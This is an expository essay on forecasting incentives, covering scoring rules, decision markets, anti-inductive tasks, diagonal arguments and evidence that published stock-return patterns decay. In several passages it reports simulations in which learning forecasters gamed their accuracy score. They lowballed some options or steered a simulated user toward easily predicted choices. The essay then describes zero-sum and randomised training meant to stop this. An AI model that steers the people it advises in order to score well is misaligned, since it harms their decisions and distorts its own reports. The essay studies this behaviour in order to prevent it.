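Suppose a firm must choose between two projects. Project A succeeds with probability 0.6 and project B with probability 0.1. An adviser who knows these probabilities gives a forecast for each project, and the firm picks the one with the higher forecast. The firm then pays the adviser according to the quadratic score of the forecast for that project alone, since it never learns how the other would have turned out.

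Honest forecasts lead the firm to choose A, and the adviser's expected score is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If the adviser calls A hopeless and honestly gives B a 10% chance, the firm chooses B, and the expected score is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. The adviser scores higher by steering the firm to a project that is very likely to fail, because its failure is easy to predict. Nobody discovers the lie about A, because the firm never tries it. Over many such decisions, the adviser's record would look calibrated, because about one in ten of the chosen projects would succeed, as forecast.

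In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if a single adviser forecasts every option and the user always chooses the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the user gets the best option.

With two options and two outcomes, the adviser gains from lying exactly when the options' chances of success add up to less than 100%. Honest forecasts score higher the further they are from 50%, and in this case the worse option's chance is further from 50%. If the chances were 90% and 40%, the adviser would score higher by being honest, because the better option would also be the more predictable one. The problem should therefore mainly affect fields where most attempts fail, such as drug development, which is also where firms most need good advice.

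A forecaster can also score better by misreporting when lives are at stake. In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit can give extra care to patients who have a 90% chance of dying without it and a 20% chance with it. Honest conditional forecasts lead the unit to give the extra care, and the forecaster's expected quadratic score is 0.68. If the forecaster claims that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the patients don't get it, and the expected score rises to 0.82.

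An adviser can end up lying without understanding any of this. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* reports simulations in which a single learning program advised a user who always took the option that looked best.

In these 2022 simulations, the program learned different strategies depending on its starting parameters. One strategy was to make forecasts that were too low for some options.

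Paying several advisers doesn't automatically help. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option, the user picks an option, and trades about the others become void. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how such a market can go wrong. In its example, a firm chooses between solar and wind energy by picking the option with the better forecast, which *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) calls the MAX rule. The market forecasts a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind, but the last trader knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. Traders are paid for improving on the previous forecast. If she corrects the solar forecast and leaves wind alone, the firm picks wind, where she has improved nothing, and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has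 no chance, the firm picks solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 for her correction. She wants the firm to choose the option about which the others were most wrong, whether or not its result is easy to predict.

### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues restore honesty by making the firm choose partly at random. Every option must have some chance of being picked, and the firm divides the adviser's score by the chance that the picked option had. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one exam question per student. If the assistant might mark any question, and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked, students have reason to prepare for all of them.

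Suppose the firm picks the project with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. An honest adviser's expected score is

0.95 × (0.52/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.82/0.05) = 1.34.

The chances cancel, so the adviser can't raise its expected score by changing which project the firm prefers. If the adviser calls A hopeless, its expected score is now −0.2 on A and 0.82 on B, for a total of 0.62.

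In a market, the randomness is necessary. If two traders disagree only about an option that the firm will never try, they expect the same score from any given forecast. The same forecast is therefore best for both, and at least one of them would have to lie to give it.

To keep the adviser honest, the firm must sometimes pick a project that it knows to be worse, which lowers its chance of success from 60% to 57.5%. It could pick the worse project less often, but then the payments become extreme. If it does so 5% of the time, the adviser receives 19.6 if the firm tries B and B fails, and loses 12.4 if B succeeds. At 0.1%, these amounts are 980 and 620. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the same trade-off and suggests asking for forecasts of something the user will observe whatever the decision. For example, a firm might ask how a test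 panel will rate each of two designs, then build the one with the better forecast. This avoids the randomness, but helps only to the extent that the panel's ratings predict sales.

Some decisions cannot acceptably be made at random. No hospital would withhold care from a few patients to check a forecast of their deaths. Hudson adds that in machine learning, a smaller chance of choosing at random requires more training data.

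### Shares in the result

A firm can also pay the adviser for a good outcome instead of an accurate forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that the rules which reliably produce the best recommendation amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project.

Suppose each share pays a dollar if the chosen project succeeds, and the firm sells 100 of them, the first for one cent, the second for two cents, and so on. If the adviser recommends A, a share is worth 60 cents on average. The adviser buys the 59 shares that cost less than that and expects a profit of $17.70. If the adviser recommends B, a share is worth 10 cents on average, and the expected profit is only 45 cents. So the adviser recommends A, and the number of shares bought reveals A's chance of success.

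The adviser then has an incentive to be honest only about the expected value of the recommended option. If the firm also pays for an accurate forecast of something else, such as how variable the profits will be, the adviser again has a reason to recommend whatever is easy to predict. Boeken and colleagues avoid this by assuming the firm knows that the expected values of any two options differ by more than some amount. The firm can then add an accuracy bonus too small to outweigh the difference.

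For example, one project earns either a million dollars or nothing, with equal chances, and another earns $450,000 for certain. Profits are measured in millions of dollars, and the quadratic score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With a bonus of 0.04 times the score, the adviser expects 0.53 from the first project and 0.49 from the second, so it recommends the first, which is worth more on average. With a bonus of 0.4 times the score, the adviser expects 0.80 from the first and 0.85 from the second, so it recommends the second.

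Oesterheld and Conitzer warn against letting any of several advisers bet against the project, since that adviser would then have a reason to want it to fail. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with experts who already have a stake in the decision. The more basic difficulty is that someone has to put a value on every outcome. A firm can use its profits, but a user who asks an AI system for life advice can't easily write down what she wants, and the advice might change what she wants or what she reports.

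### Charging only for errors

Boeken and colleagues show how to stop the quadratic score from rewarding predictable outcomes when the same forecast applies to several similar cases. With two independent cases, their method in effect penalizes the adviser by the product of the two errors. If each case succeeds with probability q and the forecast was p, the expected penalty is (q − p)², which is zero only when the forecast is correct.

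For a forecast of 10%, the charge is 0.01 if the event happens in neither case, −0.09 if it happens in one, and 0.81 if it happens in both. If 10% is correct, the expected charge is zero. Under this rule, a newspaper that printed the same forecast for many similar banks would have no reason to exaggerate. With the bank's reaction function, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each have an expected charge of zero, and every other forecast would have a positive one.

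The rule doesn't determine which of the three the newspaper prints, and it leaves a similar gap in advice about projects. An adviser who calls A hopeless and is honest about B expects a charge of zero, the same as a fully honest adviser. The rule removes the incentive to lie but doesn't penalize lying.

### Forecasters in competition

Hudson closes part of this gap by using at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. A forecaster that steers the user towards a predictable option raises everyone's accuracy equally and gains nothing. The user takes the most favourable forecast for each option, then picks the option whose forecast is best.

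Suppose two forecasters advise the firm about projects A and B. If both are honest, the firm picks A and both expect a score of zero. If both call A hopeless, the firm picks B and they still expect zero, but either could do better by telling the truth about A. The firm would then pick A, and the honest forecaster would expect a score of 0.52 − (−0.2) = 0.72, while the other would expect to lose the same amount. A forecaster who exaggerates B's chance of success to 70% gets the firm to pick B, but loses 0.72 to a rival who said 10%.

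Hudson's main theorem generalises this. If all the forecasters know the true probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the user gets the best option and an honest forecast for it. A second theorem shows that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this. Hudson concludes that incentives for honest advice are unlikely to arise by accident. With these rules, the user doesn't have to put a value on the outcomes for the forecasters, which is their main advantage over selling shares.

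When there are many options, the user can ask the forecasters to compare one half with the other, keep the better half, and repeat until one option is left. For 1,024 combinations of restaurant and dish, this takes ten comparisons.

Hudson tested the idea in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A neural network with random parameters determined the true probabilities, and a simulated user chose an action based on the forecasts. Hudson deliberately let the forecasting models learn from their effect on the user's choice during training. Models trained in the ordinary way became the most accurate about the action the user took. Their accuracy across all actions improved early on but then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. Models trained with zero-sum scores kept getting more accurate, and the user's results kept improving.

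In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. In one version of the zero-sum training, each model competed against a frozen copy of itself. This worked about as well as using a stop-gradient to prevent the models from learning through the user's choice, because the two methods adjust the model in nearly the same way. Another version randomly switched off parts of the model to produce two slightly different forecasts. It reduced steering faster and further than only removing the incentive did, possibly because the more accurate forecast then gained from having its action chosen.

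The assumption that every forecaster knows the truth is important, because one mistaken forecaster can lead to a bad decision. In the energy example, suppose one forecaster sincerely gives solar a 2/3 chance and the other knows the chance is 1/3. The firm follows the optimist and picks solar, although wind is better. The informed forecaster expects to earn 2/9 from the mistake, and could prevent it only by exaggerating wind's chances, which would cost her money. The optimist should learn from such losses over many rounds, but that doesn't help a firm that makes the decision only once. Hudson considers this problem less worrying when both forecasts come from the same model, and lists it as a question for further theory.

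### Options that nobody takes

Boeken and colleagues distinguish two kinds of forecast. One is correct for the actions people might take after reading it, and the other is also correct for the actions they certainly won't take. Forecast-invariance guarantees that the second kind has a right answer, but not that anyone will discover it. If the user always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule can make honesty about the other options strictly optimal.

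A forecaster can test some of the assumptions by varying the forecast at random and checking whether outcomes differ among people who took the same action. If they do, either the forecast affects the outcome other than through the action, or something unobserved influences both the action and the outcome. This test works only for actions that people take.

If every action has some chance of being taken, the problem largely disappears. Boeken and colleagues prove that in this case, given forecast-invariance and enough data, a single round of retraining produces correct conditional forecasts, and further rounds don't change them. The outbreak forecaster who alternated between about 2% and 98% could have stopped alternating after one round by recording outbreaks with and without official action separately. But if the officials had always acted, there would be no data on what happens when they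 don't.

Hudson proposes choosing at random only among options the user finds acceptable. This makes honest forecasts strictly best for those options, with no risk of a catastrophic choice. It would help developers who train an AI system by having it propose many actions. They can carry out only one, so they grade each action by its forecast results.

Competition also limits how far the forecasters can misjudge an option that nobody takes, but the limit is looser for worse options. Suppose project A has a 60% chance of success and project C has 50%. If one forecaster gives C only 30%, a rival can announce 61% for C. The firm then picks C, and the rival gains because its forecast is off by 11 points and the first forecaster's by 20. A rival can't gain this way if the first forecaster's error about C is less than ten points. For project B, with its true chance of 10%, a rival would have to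 exaggerate by more than 50 points to get the firm to try it, so a forecaster can give B anything from 0% to 60% without a rival being able to gain from the error.

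## What makes a task anti-inductive

Suppose one of the simulated visitors to the El Farol bar had found a rule that predicted attendance correctly every Thursday, and had shared it with the others. Everyone would have followed it, and it would have been wrong the next time. A good rule for predicting rain, by contrast, stays good even if every newspaper prints it.

The term "anti-inductive" seems to come from *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), which imagines a coin of unknown bias that lands heads nine times in a row. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next toss a (9 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 10/11, chance of heads. Yudkowsky called this a fine answer in science but one that will lose you money in finance, where the odds are probably back to fifty-fifty if everyone else saw the nine heads too.

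He later described the coin as a humorous exaggeration, and one of his readers explained why it isn't literally true. A coin's bias doesn't depend on what people believe about it, but the price of a bet does. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the next toss is heads. If the ticket still costs 50 cents after nine heads, the buyer can expect to gain about 41 cents. If everybody saw the nine heads, they will bid the price up to about 91 cents, and the buyer can expect to gain nothing, although heads is as likely as before. So predicting the coin is still an ordinary inductive task, and only making money from the prediction is anti-inductive.

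The blogger Scott Alexander used the word more broadly. In an essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020), he calls something anti-inductive if it "fights back against your attempts to understand it", and says that detecting a pattern destroys it. This is too broad, because a trader who notices that shares are cheap on Tuesdays, but buys nothing and tells nobody, leaves the pattern unchanged.

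Others have used the word in narrower senses. The podcast episode *Anti-Inductivity with Suspended Reason, Quinn Lewandowski and Crispy Chicken* (Jarvis, 2021) features two bloggers who had discussed the idea with a friend for six months before they noticed that they all meant different things. One calls a game anti-inductive if making a good move reveals information that improves other people's strategies. His example is flirting, where a gesture that seems sincere stops seeming so when too many people use it as a technique. The other also had in mind valuable things in plain view, like a twenty-dollar note on a station floor, which someone will soon grab. Their friend meant games without a final winning method, unlike noughts and crosses, where a player who has learned the right moves never needs new ones.

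### A definition

Based on what these uses have in common, we can call a task anti-inductive with respect to a pattern if success depends on the pattern, and others remove or reverse it because someone has used it or made it known.

Suppose a back street saves each driver 10 − n/20 minutes when n drivers use it. A driver who has it almost to herself saves nearly ten minutes. With 200 drivers the saving is zero, and with 300 each driver loses five minutes. The drivers remove the pattern and then reverse it just by using the street, though none of them wants to spoil the shortcut for the others.

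The others don't need to understand what is happening. One of Yudkowsky's readers compared markets to bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics. Doctors find and exploit a weakness in the bacteria, and the strains without it spread.

The definition applies to a task and a pattern together, because a task can involve many patterns and only some of them will disappear. Yudkowsky similarly calls markets anti-inductive rather than anti-regular, since only the regularities that enough people have spotted go away. A reader added that someone must also be able to profit from a regularity for it to disappear. For example, everyone knows that two shares in the same company have almost the same price, but this regularity persists because nobody can make money by driving the prices apart.

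### Noise, drift and other lookalikes

A fair roulette wheel has no pattern to exploit, so every betting system fails, even one that the casino doesn't know about and can't respond to. Anti-induction can look the same once people have exploited a pattern and made it disappear. After drivers have filled every shortcut in a town, a newcomer who compares travel times sees only chance differences, as if there had never been any shortcuts.

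Patterns can also end for reasons unrelated to their use. Tides move the sandbanks at the mouth of a river, so a ten-year-old chart is equally dangerous however many captains have relied on it. A captain can solve this problem by buying a newer chart, but newer information about shortcuts helps a driver only until other drivers get it too.

A forecast can be self-defeating without being anti-inductive. The radio station's warnings about the bridge make a jam less likely, but drivers can still plan on the self-consistent forecast of 50%. The station relies on a pattern in how drivers respond to its forecasts, and noticing the pattern doesn't change it.

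The forum post *What if human reasoning is anti-inductive?* uses the word differently, for reasoning in which seeing something makes you expect to see less of it. This makes sense for a deck of cards. The chance that the first card is an ace is 1 in 13, but if the first three cards are aces, the chance that the fourth is one too is only 1 in 49. This is an ordinary inference from the fixed number of aces, since the deck doesn't react to anyone's predictions. Someone who reasoned this way about everything would trust a method because it had never worked before. Always betting on a reversal doesn't help in anti-inductive tasks either, because an opponent can learn to predict those bets.

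### Where the inductive argument breaks

Suppose a goalkeeper has dived to the right on eight of the last ten penalties. A striker expects this habit to continue and decides to aim left from now on. After a few goals, the keeper notices and starts diving left.

The striker wrongly assumed that his future penalties would be like the ten he studied. The keeper had no reason to change his habit when strikers aimed both ways, but he has one now that he faces a striker who always aims left. The driver who finds the empty back street and posts it online makes the same mistake. She has measured 10 − n/20 for n = 1, but her claim will hold for her readers only if n stays small, and her post makes n large.

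The striker's prediction about the next penalty was reasonable, and perhaps his prediction about the one after that was too. How long his predictions stay reasonable depends on how quickly the keeper learns. The reader who brought up bacteria made the general point that induction is useful against a learning opponent to the extent that you learn faster than the opponent. If the keeper takes ten penalties to notice the pattern, the striker has ten good shots, which may be all he needs.

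Philosophers have long accepted that induction isn't guaranteed to work in all circumstances. According to *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), both the established Bayesian view and machine learning theory hold that every learning method needs assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others. In an anti-inductive task, unlike in most tasks, the circumstances depend on which method someone picks, so a method can fail because someone has adopted it.

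### Matching pennies

A more careful striker would look for a way of aiming that still works when the keeper expects it. Game theorists study this problem in a game called matching pennies. Two players each put down a coin, showing heads or tails. The guesser wins if the coins match, and the hider wins if they differ.

| How the guesser chooses | What the hider knows | How often the guesser wins |
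|---|---|---|
| Always heads | The guesser's method | 0% |
| Heads with a chance of 70% | The method, but not the result | 30% |
| Heads with a chance of 50% | The method, but not the result | 50% |
| Heads with a chance of 50% | The method and the result | 0% |

If the guesser chooses by tossing a fair coin and hides the result, the hider can't change the guesser's chance of winning. If the hider shows heads with probability q, the guesser wins with probability 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 for every q. The guesser can't guarantee more than this, because a hider who knows that the guesser prefers heads will show tails. The hider can't guarantee more than 50% either, for the same reason.

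This plan is self-consistent. The guesser can announce that she will toss a coin, the hider can believe her, and neither has any reason to do something else. The plan still works when the hider knows it because it has no pattern to exploit.

But if the hider shows heads 70% of the time out of habit, a guesser who plays safe by tossing a coin still wins only half the games, while one who always says heads wins 70%. To exploit the hider's habit, the guesser has to adopt a habit of her own, which the hider can then exploit.

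### What the other side can see

In matching pennies, the hider wants the guesser to be wrong. Drivers on a back street only want to get to town, and they respond gradually to the time they can save. If each takes the back street whenever it is faster, traffic there will increase until it no longer saves time. A traffic office could announce that about 200 drivers will use the street and save no time, and the forecast would still be correct after everyone had heard it.

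So self-consistent reasoning can give a correct answer here, but the answer doesn't help anyone get to town sooner, because drivers keep switching to the shortcut until it is no faster than their usual route. Someone who knows how far the information will spread can make a more useful prediction. If a club tells only its 50 members about the street and they all use it, the club can work out in advance that each will save 7.5 minutes. A reader of Yudkowsky's post made the same point about traders, who can allow for the effect of their own purchases when they decide whether to buy.

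Self-consistent reasoning doesn't even give a correct answer if the other side sees the answer before acting and reacts sharply to it. If the guesser says heads, the hider shows tails, and vice versa. Forecasting a probability instead doesn't help if the hider changes their choice when the forecast crosses a threshold, like the officials in the Covid example. Randomising doesn't help either, because the hider sees the result before choosing.

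The guesser can still truthfully say, "You will do the opposite of whatever I predict." This stays true when the hider hears it, but she can't use it to decide which coin to put down. To win any games, she has to hide her choice until the hider has made his, and he must be unable to work it out for himself.

### The diagonal argument

Consider any program that reads a string of zeros and ones and predicts the next digit. Someone who has a copy can use it to construct a sequence that it always gets wrong. They run the program before there are any digits, write down the opposite of its prediction, run it again on that digit, write down the opposite again, and so on. If p(x₁…xₙ) is the program's prediction after n digits, the next digit is

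xₙ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁…xₙ).

For example, suppose a program predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. It starts by predicting 0, so the first digit is 1. It then predicts 1, so the second digit is 0. Now there is a tie, so it predicts 0, and the third digit is 1. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, and the program is wrong every time.

A child could predict this sequence, and so could a program that starts with 0 and then always predicts the opposite of the last digit. After the first digit, it would never make a mistake. But applying the same construction to this second program gives a sequence of all ones, and the program that counts digits gets all of those right except the first. So both sequences are easy to predict in themselves, and each is impossible only for the program used to construct it.

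In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg uses this construction to prove that no program can learn to predict every sequence that a program can generate. Each such sequence has a successful predictor, which can run the program that generates it, but no single predictor works for all of them, even with unlimited time and data. Randomising the predictions doesn't help much, because whoever constructs the sequence can run the predictor often enough to estimate which digit it is less likely to predict, and choose that one. The predictor will then be right no more than about half the time, as in matching pennies.

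Legg also shows that the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. He measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes something, and a program for the sequence needs only the predictor and a short instruction to output the opposite of each prediction. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must therefore be at least about n bits long.

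In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to develop a formal logic of induction. As Sterkenburg explains it, Putnam required an ideal method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern. No method can meet both requirements. If a computable method gives probabilities for the next digit, someone can always choose a digit to which it gives at most 50%. The resulting sequence is computable, but the method never learns to predict it with confidence.

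In 1964, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a method that meets Putnam's first requirement. It takes a weighted average of all computable predictors and gives more weight to those that have done well. Suppose one predictor starts with a weight of 1/1,024. On any sequence, the average's total logarithmic loss exceeds that predictor's by at most ten bits (log₂ 1,024). The average therefore does nearly as well as any computable predictor, but it isn't computable, so nobody can run it. Solomonoff also proposed other versions, which the mathematician Leonid Levin later made precise, but Sterkenburg argues that they don't escape the problem either.

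The diagonal argument rules out a guarantee that covers every possible sequence. It gives no reason to distrust rain forecasts, because the weather doesn't depend on what the forecaster's program would predict. To make a predictor fail every time, someone or something has to work out each of its predictions and do the opposite. An opponent can do this with a copy of the program and the data it uses.

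### People who don't want to be predictable

Michael Scriven applied similar reasoning to people in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). He imagined a person, whom he called a contrapredictive, who cares more about proving predictions wrong than about which of the available options they choose. The contrapredictive has all the predictor's information and can calculate what follows from it in time to act.

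Suppose the information implies that the contrapredictive will turn left. He works this out and turns right, so the information implied something false. The predictor can't avoid this by keeping the prediction secret, because the contrapredictive can work it out himself. Scriven concludes that correct information about such a person can't imply what he will choose.

A person could also become harder to predict by choosing at random. A predictor would still guess correctly one time in n if there were n equally likely options, so having more options helps. In Scriven's Cold War example, a country can defend only one city and has a 75% chance of stopping an attack there. The defence works 37.5% of the time if the enemy chooses at random between two cities, and 15% of the time if it chooses among five.

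In one of Scriven's examples, a mysterious gadget predicts a contrapredictive's choices perfectly during a trial period. At first nobody has reason to trust the gadget, so its readings aren't grounds for a prediction. After enough successes they are, but the contrapredictive knows about the successes too and can do the opposite of what the gadget indicates. "The instrument, because it works, now must fail," Scriven writes. This is the striker's problem, described more than forty years before Yudkowsky's post. Scriven also advises a predictor who has secret information about someone to save it until there is a lot to gain, because using it may reveal it.

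Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that the argument tacitly assumes that both the predictor and the person avoiding prediction have enough time for their calculations. But how much each has to calculate depends on how much the other calculates.

Suppose the predictor and the avoider each have to reproduce the other's whole calculation and then need one more second. If the predictor has P seconds and the avoider has A, the predictor finishes only if P ≥ A + 1, and the avoider finishes only if A ≥ P + 1. These can't both be true, so at most one of them can finish. If the predictor finishes, the avoider never learns what to contradict, and the prediction is right. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess.

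Lewis and Richardson point out that the predictor can't escape Scriven's argument by expecting the avoider's trick and reversing the prediction. However many times the predictor reverses it, there is a final prediction, and an avoider with enough time will work it out. They add that if the avoider can take as long as he likes, so can the predictor, and then neither ever finishes. They don't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

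This reply seems to defeat Scriven's main claim, that there could be a person whom no predictor could predict. Lewis and Richardson accept the weaker claim that for any predictor there could be a person who escapes it. The diagonal argument has the same form, since it starts with a predictor and then constructs a sequence to defeat it, using a program that has enough time to run the predictor. But for any avoider there could also be a predictor powerful enough to succeed. Which of them wins depends on their computing power and on what they know about each other, though an avoider who can't out-calculate the predictor can still decide by tossing a coin.

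### Does it become inductive again?

One of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether markets would become inductive once everyone realised they were anti-inductive. Another answered that realising this only makes people less confident in their forecasts. It doesn't tell them what prices will do, so it gives them no new pattern to exploit.

If patterns reliably reversed after people discovered them, the reversal would be a pattern too. A striker could predict when the keeper was about to change sides, the keeper could learn to expect that, and so on. The cycle could end only when neither had a pattern left to exploit, as when both players in matching pennies choose by tossing a coin.

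People might also give up looking for patterns. If every driver assumes that any shortcut must already be full, the back street will be empty, and the first driver who checks will save nearly ten minutes. So the belief that there are no good shortcuts becomes false if everyone acts on it. If drivers consider the effort of checking equivalent to a one-minute delay, we should expect about 180 of them on the back street instead of 200, because the shortcut then saves 10 − 180/20 = 1 minute, which just offsets that effort.

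Some generalisations about anti-inductive tasks can stay true even when they are widely known, though. "New shortcuts fill up within a month" may stay true because no driver can benefit by keeping a shortcut empty. A driver can learn this from experience and use it to decide whether a shortcut is worth looking for.

### What to ask about a task

Before relying on a pattern, it helps to ask a few questions about the other people involved:

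- Does anyone gain by using the same pattern, or by making the method fail?
- Will they learn the answer before they act, or only afterwards?
- Could they work it out themselves, with the data and time they have?
- How quickly can they respond, and how long does the pattern need to last?
- What will the method still be worth once they have responded?

A newspaper's forecast of a bank run strongly influences depositors, but they don't gain by proving it wrong, so the task isn't anti-inductive in this respect.

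Spammers gain by getting past a spam filter that looks for certain phrases, and they can change their wording as soon as they notice that their messages aren't arriving. With a copy of the filter, they could test each message before sending it, so publishing the filter would make it less useful. The filter will work for longer if it looks for something spammers can't change without defeating their own purpose, such as a request for the reader's bank details.

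## Financial markets as a test of anti-induction

Suppose a share costs $100 and traders learn that it will be worth $110 tomorrow. Everyone wants to buy at $100, but as one of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out, nobody who has heard the news wants to sell at that price, so the price rises to about $110 today. "The share will be worth $110 tomorrow" is still correct after everyone has heard it, but "the share will rise by $10 tomorrow" is not, because it has already risen.

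Markets are the standard example of anti-induction. They are also a good place to measure it, because economists have decades of price data and know the month in which a journal published research on a given pattern.

### Samuelson's proof

Samuelson (2015) turned the argument into a theorem in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, first published in 1965. He assumed that the price on any day is the traders' best estimate, given everything they know that day, of what the asset will be worth later. Their estimate will change tomorrow as they learn more, but they can't expect it to change in a particular direction, because if they expected a higher estimate tomorrow, they would already have raised today's. The expected change is therefore zero, and past price changes don't help anyone predict the next one. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. Samuelson also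 extended the result to prices that grow at a constant average rate.

A martingale can go up more often than it goes down. For example, after the coin of unknown bias has landed heads nine times in a row, a ticket that pays a dollar if the twentieth toss is heads is worth 10/11 of a dollar, or 90.9 cents. The ticket will be worth 11/12 of a dollar, or 91.7 cents, if the next toss is heads, and 10/12, or 83.3 cents, if it is tails. So the price rises by about 0.76 cents ten times out of eleven and falls by about 7.6 cents the other time, and the average change is zero. A forecaster who says the price will probably go up is usually right, but trading on that forecast earns nothing on average.

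The theorem assumes that traders properly anticipate prices, so it can't show that they do so in any actual market. Sims (1980), in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices*, points out that prices in a competitive market need not be martingales. For example, if people are more afraid of losses in a recession, they will pay less for shares then, and average returns afterwards will be higher.

### Why some predictability must remain

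In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz asked why traders would pay for the research they need to anticipate prices. If prices revealed everything that research could discover, traders could learn it from the price for free, and nobody would pay for the research. But then prices would not reflect the information, and a trader who did pay could make a large profit. Similarly, the back street stays one minute faster because checking it takes drivers a minute.

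In their model, the return on a risky asset is θ + ε. Traders can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε. Those who pay buy more when θ is high, which raises the price, so the others can infer something about θ from it. They can't infer θ exactly because the supply of the asset also varies at random, so a high price could be due to informed traders buying or to little of the asset being on sale.

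Traders go on paying for information until it makes them no better off than the people who don't pay. If this happens when some traders are informed and others aren't, then

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1)/n,

where ρ² is the share of the variation in θ that the price reveals, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If n is 1 and a × c is 0.05, about 10.5% of the variation in θ stays hidden. If the information becomes ten times cheaper, only about 1% does.

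The random variation in supply doesn't appear in the formula. More variation hides the informed traders' purchases better, but this leads more people to become informed, and the two effects cancel. With no random variation, the model has no equilibrium, because the price reveals the information as soon as anyone pays for it. In the usual case, traders exploit a pattern until the profit from it only just covers the cost of finding it, which Grossman and Stiglitz call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

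### What happened to 97 published patterns

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 characteristics, such as a high return over recent months, that academic papers had found to predict which American shares would do better than others. For most of these characteristics, they imagined an investor who each month buys the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and sells short the fifth with the worst, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. They compared this investor's returns over three periods.

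| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% | – |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

(The estimated declines compare each predictor with its own earlier returns, so they differ a little from the declines in the averages.)

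The middle period separates the effect of statistical bias from the effect of traders. A researcher who tests a thousand useless signals at the usual 5% level will find about fifty that seem to work. These flukes should stop working in new data, whether or not anyone has read about them. The 26% decline before publication is therefore an upper limit on the effect of statistical bias, since traders who saw an early draft may have caused some of it. That leaves at least 32 percentage points of the decline after publication attributable to traders who learned the pattern from the published paper.

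Returns might also have fallen because trading became cheaper for everyone. To check this, McLean and Pontiff compared each pattern's returns with the average across patterns in the same month, which removes any trend they all share. The decline after publication was still 53%. Other evidence suggests that traders caused the decline. After publication, people traded more in the shares concerned and sold short more of those predicted to do badly. Returns after publication were lowest for patterns in shares that are cheap and safe to trade. A pattern's returns also began to move more closely with those of other published patterns, and less closely with those of patterns not yet published.

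However, the data reject both a complete disappearance of the patterns and no change at all. About 42% of the original return remained, or roughly 3% a year before trading costs. In the first two years after publication, returns were about as high as just before it, and they fell further in the third. A trader who read the journals promptly would therefore have had a couple of fairly good years.

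### How much of the decline is due to traders?

Later researchers disagree about the size of the statistical part. *Anomalies across the globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2018) summarises two estimates. Linnainmaa and Roberts studied 36 patterns based on company accounts in the years before and after the original samples. Average returns, adjusted for market risk, were about 60% lower in both periods than in the original samples. Traders in the earlier years couldn't have learned from papers that didn't exist yet, so Linnainmaa and Roberts attribute the drop to data mining. Chen and Zimmermann estimate that correcting for bias lowers returns by only 12%.

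Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, measure the decline in the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average gain divided by how much the gains fluctuate. The year of publication alone explains 30% of the differences in decline between patterns, with larger declines for newer ones. This fits both explanations, since investors may be putting more money into each newly published pattern, or researchers may be searching harder for patterns and finding more flukes.

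Jacobs and Müller repeated the comparison with 241 patterns in 39 countries. In the United States, returns were 38% lower after the original sample period and 62% lower after publication, much as McLean and Pontiff had found. None of the other 38 countries had a reliable decline after publication. A modest decline could go unnoticed in any one small market, but that is a less plausible explanation for all 38 results.

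Most of the patterns were found in American data, so foreign shares in later years are a clean test of whether they were flukes. The patterns' returns there were about two thirds of the original American ones. This suggests that luck accounts for at most about a third of a typical published return, which is hard to reconcile with the 60% that Linnainmaa and Roberts attribute to it.

The result also matters for the definition of anti-induction, because it implies that publishing a pattern doesn't destroy it unless people also trade on it. After all, an investor in Frankfurt can read the same journals as one in New York. Jacobs and Müller suspect that barriers to investment keep arbitrageurs (traders who profit from wrong prices) out of many foreign markets. Consistent with this, the only foreign patterns that sometimes declined after publication were the ones that seemed easiest to exploit,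 such as those in large companies' shares.

### Language models that read the news

In Grossman and Stiglitz's terms, a language model that can judge a company's news lowers the cost of information, so prices should reveal more and the remaining profits should shrink. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023, last revised 2025), Lopez-Lira and Tang gave GPT-4 headlines about 4,123 American companies and asked whether each headline was good, bad or neutral for the share price. All the headlines were from after September 2021, when the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have learned the outcomes in training.

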